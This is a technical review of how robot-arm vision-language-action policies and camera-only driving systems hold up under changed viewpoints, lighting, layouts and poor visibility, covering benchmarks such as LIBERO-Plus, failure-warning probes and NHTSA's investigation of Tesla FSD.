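The study also included three pairs of models that help show how much the transformer design contributes by itself. Each pair had a ResNet and a transformer of similar size, trained on the same images with the same method. The transformer did much better under altered conditions in two pairs, and the third pair showed little difference. The random alterations that developers apply to training images seemed to matter more than whether the training used labels.

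In their last experiment, Burns and colleagues had a real robot try to pick up a screwdriver after 50 demonstrations, with the lighting and the screwdriver's position changed for the test. They compared MVP, a transformer designed for robot control, with MoCo-v3, a general-purpose one with a high Jaccard index. The policy with MoCo-v3 succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and the one with MVP in none. The 95% intervals, roughly 17% to 69% and 0% to 28%, overlap, so this supports the simulations only weakly. The failures were more informative, because the arm reached for the wrong place with MVP, while with MoCo-v3 it reliably found the screwdriver but more often than not failed to find a good place to grip it.

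## Robot arms when the camera or the objects move

A typical laboratory arm has one camera on a stand beside the table and often a second on its wrist. People bump stands, swap lenses and put objects in new places. A person watching the scene would barely notice these changes, and the image usually still contains what the robot needs, so most of the resulting failures come from distribution shift.

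### Seven changes to a simulated table

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 40 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket, and changed one of seven factors at a time. They moved the camera on the stand up to twice as far away, swung it round the scene by 15° to 75°, or turned it on the spot by a few degrees. They also varied the arm's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the textures of the table and walls, and the layout of the objects, and they blurred or fogged the images.

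The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested. OpenVLA is a freely available VLA that uses only the stand camera. Its descendant OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera, but Fei and colleagues trained one version without it. π0 and its variant π0-FAST come from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting posture | Wording | Light | Textures | Blur and fog | Layout |
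|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

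Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting posture hurt performance most overall. When the stand camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera lost 37 percentage points and the version without one lost 79. When the lighting changed, they lost 11 and 27 points. The wrist camera did not help when the arm started in a different posture, probably because it is mounted on the arm and its view changes too.

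However, the test favors policies that use a wrist camera. *ViewDreamer* (2026) points out that LIBERO-Plus moves only the stand camera, so the wrist view stays exactly as it was in training. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) masks the wrist view because a policy can otherwise rely on the undisturbed camera.

In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, the successor to π0, on LIBERO's longest tasks, moving each camera in turn. π0.5 succeeded in 49.0% of attempts when the stand camera moved and in 28.6% when the wrist camera did. GeoAware-VLA, a policy designed to cope with new viewpoints, succeeded in 82.9% of attempts in the first case and 5.2% in the second. The researchers also observed that moving the wrist camera by 3 cm can halve the success rate. A wrist camera therefore protects a policy against changes to the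 other camera, but the policy may depend on it so heavily that moving it does more harm than moving the other one.

Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs, running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times per condition. Call the success rate s₀₀ with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ with one of them, and s₁₁ with both. If the changes acted independently, the share of the original success that survives both would equal the product of the shares that survive each:

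s₁₁/s₀₀ = (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀).

If one change leaves 80% of the original success and another leaves 70%, the pair should leave 56% if their effects are independent. Fei and colleagues measured interaction as a covariance over the successful attempts, which is negative exactly when the pair leaves less than this product. It was consistently negative, so testing one change at a time makes a policy look more robust than it would be in a room where both the light and the camera have changed.

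### Stray text in the instructions

π0 has a wrist camera and still fell to 15.8% when the stand camera moved, which seems to contradict the benefit of a second view. Most of that collapse appears to come from a flaw in the test. The released LIBERO-Plus software adds each variant's settings to the instruction. In an example from *La-JEPA* (2026), the sentence about putting soup in a basket ends with "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) counts 8,493 variants with such text out of 10,030 in the finished benchmark, which is every variant except those that reword the instruction.

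When Fei and colleagues ran the finished benchmark's 1,599 camera variants, π0 succeeded in 13.8% of attempts. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HOMEWARD*, ran the same variants with the ordinary task instructions, and π0 succeeded in 68.0%. They also report reproducing the earlier results with the benchmark's own instructions, which points to the stray text as the cause. The stray text explains much less of the losses of the other two policies that both groups tested. With clean instructions, OpenVLA-OFT rose from 56.4% to 62.5% and OpenVLA from 0.8% to 3.6%. Wrist cameras look more useful after the correction, since π0's low score was the one striking exception and most of that gap has gone.

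π0's score of 6.6% for changed starting postures deserves the same suspicion, because those instructions carried extra text as well. The flaw also distorts the comparison between kinds of change. Fei and colleagues found it surprising that rewording the instruction did relatively little harm, an average loss of 25 points across the ten policies. But the reworded instructions were the only ones in the benchmark without stray text, so the other changes had an additional way to cause failure.

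### What the diagnostic tests rule out

Fei and colleagues ran several further experiments to find out what the policies had learned. In one, they replaced all the camera images with black frames, and success fell almost to zero. A policy that replayed a memorised movement regardless of its camera images would have performed as before, so the result rules out blind replay in the policies they tested. It shows little about how those policies use the images, because black frames are unlike anything in their training.

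Three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts when only the stand camera was blacked out. The close-up view from the wrist was often enough to finish the task, which helps explain why changed lighting harmed policies with a wrist camera so little. Three policies that relied only on the stand camera lost between 50 and 72 points when the lighting changed. The fingers can block even a wrist camera's view of an object once they close around it, which is when touch becomes most informative.

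Another experiment tested two kinds of layout change separately. Adding objects to the table had only a small effect on five of the policies, including π0 and UniVLA. Moving the target object hurt performance much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised where objects usually are instead of learning to recognise them.

That reading is plausible, but the success rates alone don't establish it. A policy might locate the moved object correctly and still fail because the demonstrations contained no suitable movement for reaching it there. A researcher would have to record where the arm goes to tell the two explanations apart. The policy has memorised the position if the arm reaches for the old one, and lacks practice with the movement if the arm reaches for the object but fumbles the grasp.

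In the language experiments, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one on the set of tasks that involve different grocery items, and it did much worse only on the longest tasks. The researchers then named a different object in the same scene and changed the definition of success to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the recorded attempts show the arm carrying out the original task, for example picking up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

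This is strong evidence that OpenVLA-OFT mostly ignored the instruction in those scenes. Shortcut learning would produce this behavior if each training scene nearly always came with one particular task.

Fei and colleagues go further and conclude that almost all the models ignore language. The effect of the stray text on π0 is evidence against this, since a few added words and numbers would not have harmed a policy that ignored its instruction. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that policies differ in how much they respond to the instruction, using a separate simulated benchmark, *Colosseum V2*. Paraphrasing the instruction changed the success of ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, by less than 1%. On two-armed tasks, a paraphrase reduced π0.5's success by 64% relative to its normal rate, an empty instruction by 72% and random English words by 91%.

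A policy can respond to the wording of an instruction without understanding it. A related benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, includes tests that change the task, but *RageVLA* (2026) explains that the usual software still gives the policy the old instruction, so the robot carries out the old task and the software scores it on the new one. π0.5 scored 4% in this test and 26% in a rerun that gave it the new instruction. The flawed test exaggerated the failure, but the policy still failed about three times in four with the right instruction.

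### Recalibrating the image features

Fei and colleagues tried to fix this by training on more varied scenes. They generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations under changed conditions and used them to retrain a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With changed starting postures, which the new data did not include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

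The camera result also depended on how similar the test viewpoints were to those used in training. The two sets differed by only 5° on the sphere around the scene. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a different set of viewpoints to test a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus data. The model succeeded in 65.2% of attempts overall and 42.1% at the largest viewpoint shifts.

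Li and colleagues propose a different explanation. They divide a VLA into the image encoder, which represents where things are, and the later parts, which combine that representation with the instruction to produce a movement. On their account, the later parts still work, but a new viewpoint shifts the encoder's output outside the range they normally receive. If so, a small correction to that output should reverse most of the drop in success rate.

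They tested this on π0.5, whose encoder represents each image patch as a list of 2,048 numbers, F. Their correction multiplies and shifts each number:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β,

where ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. The correction has one γ and one β for each of the 2,048 positions in the list, which makes 4,096 learned numbers, and it applies the same ones to every patch. Everything else in the policy stays fixed. After training on one demonstration per task, success from new viewpoints rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting the layers inside the encoder, with 4.7 million learned numbers, brought it to 90.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusted 467 million and reached 90.3%.

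These gains suggest that the policy's failures with a moved camera did not come from a lack of skill in its later parts. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that with a shifted camera, a policy's first planned motion pointed within 1° to 4° of the right direction, but its length was off by 17% to 28%. This error looks more like poor calibration than a failure to understand the scene.

The two diagnoses are compatible because they concern different changes. When only the camera moves, each object stays where the policy learned to reach for it, so correcting the image features can make an old movement work again. The same correction might not help if the soup has moved and the policy still reaches for its old position. The correction also needs a new demonstration for each task, so somebody has to notice that the camera has moved and then steer the robot through the tasks again.

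### Redrawing the picture from the old viewpoint

Heo and colleagues' AnyCamVLA avoids the need for new demonstrations by changing the images before the unmodified policy receives them. A separate neural network takes the images from the moved cameras, and the old and new camera positions, and generates what the cameras would have recorded from their old positions. Generating the images takes about 37 milliseconds for two views, fast enough for a policy that runs ten times a second.

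When the stand camera was moved by up to 15 cm and 60°, redrawing the camera's images raised π0.5's average success rate from 69.9% to 94.5%, and from 45.0% to 92.5% at the largest shifts. Retraining π0.5 on demonstrations rendered from many viewpoints instead gave an average of 87.2%. In a further experiment, such retraining gradually lowered success from the original viewpoint. When the wrist camera moved, redrawing raised success on the longest tasks from 28.6% to 88.6%.

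A poor redrawing can be worse than none. On the longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 49.0% of attempts when the stand camera was moved and the image was not corrected. Warping the image as if the whole scene lay flat on the table reduced this to 31.7%. The image generator gave 33.2% before Heo and colleagues trained it further on images from 491 simulated scenes, and 88.6% afterwards. The method also requires the moved camera's position, and it can fail if the new view hides a large part of what the old one showed.

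Lyu and colleagues' HOMEWARD removes the need to measure the moved camera's position, partly by using feedback from the robot's own body. A pretrained network compares the live image with one reference image from the old viewpoint, estimates the camera's new position and the distance to each point in the scene, and reprojects the scene. On one group of tasks, this step alone lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 79.7% to 72.8%. The network handled the table and the objects reasonably well, but it rendered the thin, shiny, moving arm as scattered pieces.

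The robot's joint sensors measure the position of its arm without a camera, so HOMEWARD draws the arm's moving parts from the joint angles and places that drawing over the reprojected scene. Success rose to 91.4%, about the same as the 90.4% that Lyu and colleagues obtained by reprojecting with the simulator's exact distances and camera positions. Across all 1,599 camera variants, the complete method raised success from 62.5% to 77.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 68.0% to 91.2% for π0 and from 76.5% to 95.1% for π0.5.

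In this example of complementary fusion, proprioception supplied the arm's position, which the vision network estimated badly, and the camera supplied everything else. The designers also had to decide which part of the image should come from each sense. When they drew the whole robot, including the pedestal that the tabletop normally hides, the drawing covered part of the workspace and the success rate fell to 39.0%.

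Proprioception can introduce errors too. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested GR00T-N1.7, another VLA, with three increasing levels of noise in the reported position of the hand, and the model's success rate was 59.5%, 33.5% and 16.5%. With three increasing camera shifts, it was 63%, 46% and 29%.

### Newer policies and inconsistent scores

In 2025, the best unmodified policy scored 69.6% overall on the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark. By late 2026, overall scores were much higher. Several of the policies that now score highest are world-action models, which learn how to move and also how to predict changes in the scene. *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8% overall without training on the benchmark's altered scenes. It reports 84.4% with moved cameras and 83.7% with changed starting postures. In Fei and colleagues' original tests, no policy reached 70% on either.

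Other recent models with similar overall scores still struggle when the camera moves. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% with changed starting postures, but 60.9% with moved cameras and 58.4% with rearranged objects. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% overall and 58.1% with moved cameras. Training on the LIBERO-Plus data raised its moved-camera score to 95.4%, much as it had for OpenVLA-OFT a year earlier.

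Small differences between these scores mean little, because laboratories get very different results for models with the same name. *LoopVLA* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5 at 65.0% overall, while *CogACT2* (2026) lists it at 84.4%. The stray text may account for part of the gap. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) passes it to the policy unchanged, while other studies remove it. *Label-free Self-repair of Visual Fragility in World Action Models* (2026) tested one recent model with moved cameras and found a success rate of 32.0% with the text and 43.9% without it.

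Colosseum V2 independently tests these trends on 28 tasks, with one-armed and two-armed robots and 19 kinds of change. Morgan and colleagues trained ACT and π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per task and ran each policy 200 times per task and condition. Changes in appearance and camera position reduced ACT's success by an average of about 29% on both robots, and π0.5's by 8% with one arm and 10% with two. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefited from its pretraining on web images and its much larger image encoder, which has about 400 million parameters, compared with 11 million for ACT's.

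Pretraining helped less when the objects started in new positions. The new positions reduced π0.5's success by 12.9% with one arm and 51.4% with two, compared with 21.8% and 40.9% for ACT. The pattern resembles the split in LIBERO-Plus between changes to a scene's appearance and changes to where the arm must go.

However, neither policy was good at the unchanged tasks. ACT succeeded in 29.2% of one-armed and 44.5% of two-armed attempts, and π0.5 in 21.2% and 12.6%. When a policy rarely succeeds, its success rate can't fall much. Morgan and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding tasks with a base rate below 10% from the averages, but π0.5's apparent robustness with two arms is still measured against a low starting rate.

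### Does the fragility carry over to real arms?

Policies also lose performance on a real robot when conditions change, but simulation predicts the size of the losses poorly. Morgan and colleagues rebuilt five of the one-armed tasks with a real robot and trained ACT on 60 real demonstrations of each. They ran it 20 times per task under each of seven conditions, including new table colours, different lighting and objects of another size. Across the 35 combinations, simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in real ones (R² = 0.49). Simulation was better at predicting what share of its normal success rate the policy would keep, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points. None of the seven conditions involved moving the camera.

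Heo and colleagues tested the effect of moving a camera on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as putting a lemon in a bowl, then replaced one of its two cameras with one in a different position. The success rate fell on all four tasks. The arm still moved close to the right object but failed to grasp or place it precisely, which is consistent with the small distance errors that Lyu and colleagues measured in simulation. Redrawing the image restored the success rate to about what it was with the original viewpoint. Because there were ten attempts per task, the experiment gives better evidence for the direction of both effects than for their size.

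A two-armed robot in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) did far worse under changes that most policies with a wrist camera had handled fairly well in LIBERO-Plus. Its standard policy, Fast-WAM, succeeded in 80.7% of attempts under familiar conditions, but only 10.0% in low light and 0.7% and 1.3% on two unfamiliar tabletops (about one and two successes in 150 attempts). These drops are too large to be due to chance. A good score on changed textures in simulation therefore does not guarantee that a robot will work on a new table.

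The remedy was to change the robot's training while keeping the same sensors. The retrained policy succeeded in 78.0% and 65.3% of attempts on the two tabletops and 72.7% in low light, and its success rate under familiar conditions rose to 86.0%. Extra objects on the table remained difficult, and success there rose only from 49.3% to 56.0%. The low-light result suggests that the dark images still contained much of the information the robot needed, and that the original policy had not learned to use it.

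### Looking for signs of failure inside the policy

A robot that could detect a coming failure might stop, ask for help or take another measurement. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for such a signal in OpenVLA's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an action. They ran the policy 20 times on each of five of LIBERO's longest tasks. When they repeated the runs from the same starting arrangements with a black rectangle over part of the image, the success rate fell from 57% to 17%.

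They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the activations h at each step into a score between 0 and 1:

r = σ(w · h + b).

w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ is a function that maps any number into that range. The probe should give high scores to the last 15 steps before a failure and low scores to other steps. A program marked the time of each failure as the moment when the robot dropped the object, went for the wrong one or stopped making progress. If none of these happened, it used the end of the attempt.

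Mahato and Ren measured the result with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a random step from shortly before a failure gets a higher score than a random step from the rest, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The best probe reached 0.972 on failed attempts with the black rectangle. A simpler method, which checked how much OpenVLA's actions varied when the image shifted slightly, scored 0.496.

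A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the dangerous steps are. Suppose 30 of 1,000 steps precede a failure, and the monitor flags 27 of them along with 5% of the other 970. That makes about 76 flags, of which only 36% are correct. Mahato and Ren also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on rarity because it averages the share of correct flags over different thresholds. The best probe scored 0.352.

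With a threshold set from undisturbed runs, the same probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed attempt. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43% of these attempts, but one correct warning per failure would account for only about 0.43 warnings per attempt. A supervisor who stopped the robot at each warning would interrupt it several times in a typical task, usually unnecessarily.

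Even the AUROC probably overstates how well the monitor works. The probe was fitted and tested on attempts with the same tasks, starting arrangements and random seed, so it could have learned features of particular episodes. It might also have learned to recognise how far an attempt had progressed, because failures dated to the end of an attempt always come late. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering part of it, without refitting the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

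A usable monitor would need to be tested on new starting arrangements, with its threshold set on separate data. It would also have to warn people early enough for them to act. Late warnings can also be a problem for drivers supervising a car. The robot would then need a safe way to respond. Repeating the last action or stopping halfway through a task doesn't show what went wrong, and stopping may create a new problem if the robot is holding a full cup.

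## Camera-only driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses only cameras to perceive the road. It steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary roads, but the driver remains responsible and has to take over when it fails. A late warning is more dangerous at motorway speed than in a tabletop laboratory experiment, so if low sun or a cloud of dust blinds the cameras, the driver needs to be warned early enough to act.

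### From four crashes to nine

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating four crashes in which a Tesla had driven into glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone.

By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

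The alleged defect has narrowed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla, described it as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. A car that recognised fog and kept driving too fast would have fitted that description. Since March 2026, the alleged defect has been a failure of FSD's degradation detection system to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla could in principle fix that by making the warnings reliable and early, without adding a sensor. The narrower definition also makes sense only for a car with a driver to warn.

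According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the first phase found that, in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD missed the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not make clear whether these crashes are among the nine.

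The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and judged that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The update would probably not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

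In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. It also asks whether 15 public statements were accurate, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

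### Recognising an impaired view

Vehicle-detection software can give the same output, "no vehicle", for an empty road and for one obscured by dust. The car therefore needs a separate estimate of whether its cameras would have shown a vehicle if one had been there.

Tesla appears to train a classifier to make this estimate. In its July letter, NHTSA names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train them and at what score they trigger. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise the obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue the alert, and how long after the alert FSD disengages.

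These delays matter because the driver also needs time. Suppose a driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up and brake, and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second, the car travels

2.5v + v²/14

metres between the alert and a complete stop. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) this is 139 metres. If fog limits the cameras to 80 metres, an alert that comes when a stopped lorry appears is already too late. The driver could stop within 80 metres only from about 20 metres per second (73 km/h) or less. At higher speeds, the system has to warn about the fog itself, before it has detected anything to hit, or slow the car down on its own.

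A system that warns this early will often warn when the road is clear. Raising the trigger score reduces these false alarms but makes the system miss more real cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections.

### Radar and the argument for cameras alone

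Tesla's cars used radar as well as cameras until the company began to phase out radar in mid-2021. A radar sends out radio waves and uses the time the echo takes to return to measure an object's distance. It uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast the object is moving towards or away from the car. The waves from a typical car radar are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog that scatters visible light. But they give a coarse picture, and a simple radar may not distinguish a stopped car from a sign above the road.

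Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars that had it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explaining at the time that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR [signal-to-noise ratio]". He was claiming that radar added more error than information. Musk added that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks. He has also argued publicly that sensors which contradict each other create ambiguity, and that this is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor.

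This argument has some merit. A radar echo from a bridge can make a car brake on an empty road, and, as with the robot's peg, a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. But switching off the radar only removes the disagreement, and the cameras can still be wrong. Fusion often fails because the software misjudges how reliable each sensor is, so Musk's claim may have been true of Tesla's radar and how its software used it, but not of radar in general.

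A calculation with invented numbers shows what the software would have to get right. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a stopped vehicle ahead. The radar reports an obstacle 90% of the time if the vehicle is there and 5% of the time if it isn't, and now it reports one. The cameras detect nothing. In clear air they would miss such a vehicle once in 1,000 times, and they never report a vehicle that doesn't exist. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the odds of a vehicle are

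1/99 × 0.9/0.05 × 0.001,

which is a chance of about 0.02%, so the car can reasonably ignore the radar. In thick dust the cameras would miss nine vehicles in ten. The last factor becomes 0.9 and the chance rises to 14%, which is a good reason to slow down. With the cameras alone, it would be 0.9%.

The sensor readings are identical in the two cases. Software that didn't detect the dust would use the clear-air figure and ignore a correct radar warning. A car with radar therefore still needs to detect when its cameras are impaired, but it can then fall back on the radar.

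The comparison with human drivers supports camera-only driving in ordinary conditions, if the cameras and software are good enough. It is a weaker argument in dense fog or dust, where people can't see well either and have to slow down or stop.

Unlike Tesla, Waymo equips its driverless taxis with radar and lidar as well as cameras, so that one sensor can compensate for another's weaknesses. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) reports that Tesla's competitors and many experts have warned that cameras alone may be too unreliable in poor visibility. Extra sensors do not solve every visibility problem, since smoke led to a recall of robotaxis from Zoox, which also uses several kinds of sensors.

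Tesla gave NHTSA a document called "Radar Saves Us" during the first phase of the investigation, and it may contain some of the company's thinking on radar. In the July letter, NHTSA calls it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision alone. The agency wants the emails and meeting notes behind it, the test records, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla thought radar prevented failures, but the document could equally describe a few cases in which radar helped, or an argument that the company considered and rejected for good reasons.

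### Counting photons

Tesla has also said it can solve the problem of glare with its existing cameras. According to NHTSA, the company said on an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare.

The term probably refers to giving the neural network the raw light measurements from the camera chip. Cameras normally process these measurements into a picture that looks good to people, which can compress the brightest and darkest areas until details disappear. For example, a chip that records 4,096 levels of brightness may produce a picture with 256. A network that receives the raw measurements could detect a car in an area that looks all white in the picture.

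Raw values can't restore everything, however. A pixel that has reached its maximum value no longer registers differences in brightness. Even below that limit, glare adds noise. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. Suppose a pixel showing a grey car receives 1,000 photons and a pixel showing the road beside it receives 1,200. The random variation is about 32 photons, so the difference of 200 stands out. If sunlight scattered inside the lens adds 99,000 photons to both pixels, the variation rises to about 316 and hides the difference. Averaging over 100 neighbouring pixels would bring it back, but would blur the fine detail a car needs to detect something small or far away.

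Photon counting could therefore reduce the effect of glare considerably but not eliminate it. It would help less with fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide a technical description and test results, list the cars that have the feature, and assess whether it would have helped in each crash.

### Braking for nothing

The removal of radar also came up in an older investigation of Teslas that braked for no apparent reason. NHTSA opened the case in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows across the road.

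NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, after removing duplicates, and no collisions. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars stayed in their lanes. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

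NHTSA wrote in its closing document that some behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This counts somewhat against Musk's explanation, because removing a noisy sensor should make unnecessary braking less frequent. But NHTSA does not say what the behaviour was or how closely it followed the change, and it notes that complaints also rose around a recall and press coverage.

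Reports of false braking fell after Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, even though the company had not brought back radar. Better software may therefore have corrected much of the false braking. The closing document doesn't show whether the updates also made the cars more likely to miss real obstacles, which is why NHTSA's question about that trade-off in the visibility case is important.

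### What nine crashes can show

The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD can keep driving with impaired cameras without warning the driver in time. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that this can happen, especially if the cars recorded their camera footage and alerts. NHTSA has requested video and other logs from each crash.

The crashes do not show how often this happens, or whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a person driving the same road. NHTSA selected them because FSD was in use, visibility was poor and a crash followed. Calculating a crash rate requires the distance FSD has driven in such conditions without crashing, but NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, not by visibility. Even with the exact distance, nine crashes would give only a rough estimate of the rate. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a count of nine is compatible with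 an expected number from about 4 to 17.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify crashes consistently because of limitations in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA began an audit because Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the events (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA filings show*, describe further deaths in crashes where Tesla's systems were reportedly engaged. Federal records of such crashes are heavily redacted, so outsiders know even less than the agency.

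The crashes also don't show that radar would have prevented them. Testing that would require comparing similar cars with and without radar in similar fog. Tesla may have data that comes close, because it switched off the radar in cars already on the road. Comparing how those cars performed in poor visibility before and after the change would be more informative than nine crashes, although the camera software was changing over the same period. NHTSA has asked for any such tests and comparisons, along with the distance at which each sensor can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

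Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, crash details and the tests around the switch to cameras alone. The investigation still seemed to be open in early December, but the evidence is thin. It comes from *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a machine-written Chinese article that describes the investigation as under way.

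### Driving in unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift can also cause failures on roads that a car's cameras record clearly. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured this with policies that turn camera images into steering and throttle commands. They ran each policy 100 times per condition in VISTA, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives. A run succeeded if the car completed 200 steps at 30 frames a second, or just under seven seconds, without an event such as a collision or leaving the road.

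The table shows how much success fell on average when a single condition differed from training.

| Change from training to test | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Countryside to city | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals on the road | 10% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Dry weather to rain | 7% |

Performance fell far more with some changes, by 67% from night to day and 85% from autumn to spring. The effect of a change therefore depended heavily on the conditions the policy started in.

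The results for individual policies are a reason to read the table with caution. One policy, trained on dry summer days in the countryside, succeeded in 60.6% of attempts in the city by day, 80.7% in the city in rain and 84.8% in the city at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore useful edges at night, but that wouldn't explain the higher success rate in rain. Because the simulator works from recorded drives, the dry daytime recordings may have come from harder roads. If so, the drops in the table partly measure differences between roads.

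The comparison between policies is more reliable, since they were tested on the same routes. Under changed conditions, a small vision transformer trained from scratch succeeded in 57.2% of attempts, compared with 40.4% for a convolutional network. When Mallak and Maalouf gave the transformer image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision-language model, its success rate rose to 88.5%. However, BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per image, and a car at 30 metres per second travels about 70 metres in that time. Features from CLIP, another pretrained model, gave 86.4% and were fast enough to be practical, taking about four times as long as the small transformer's 17 milliseconds.

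More varied training data also helped. Adding night drives in the countryside raised the BLIP-2 policy's success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%. Giving a transformer the last 16 frames instead of one lowered its success under changed conditions from 57.2% to 49.2%, even though earlier frames can show a vehicle that is now hidden.

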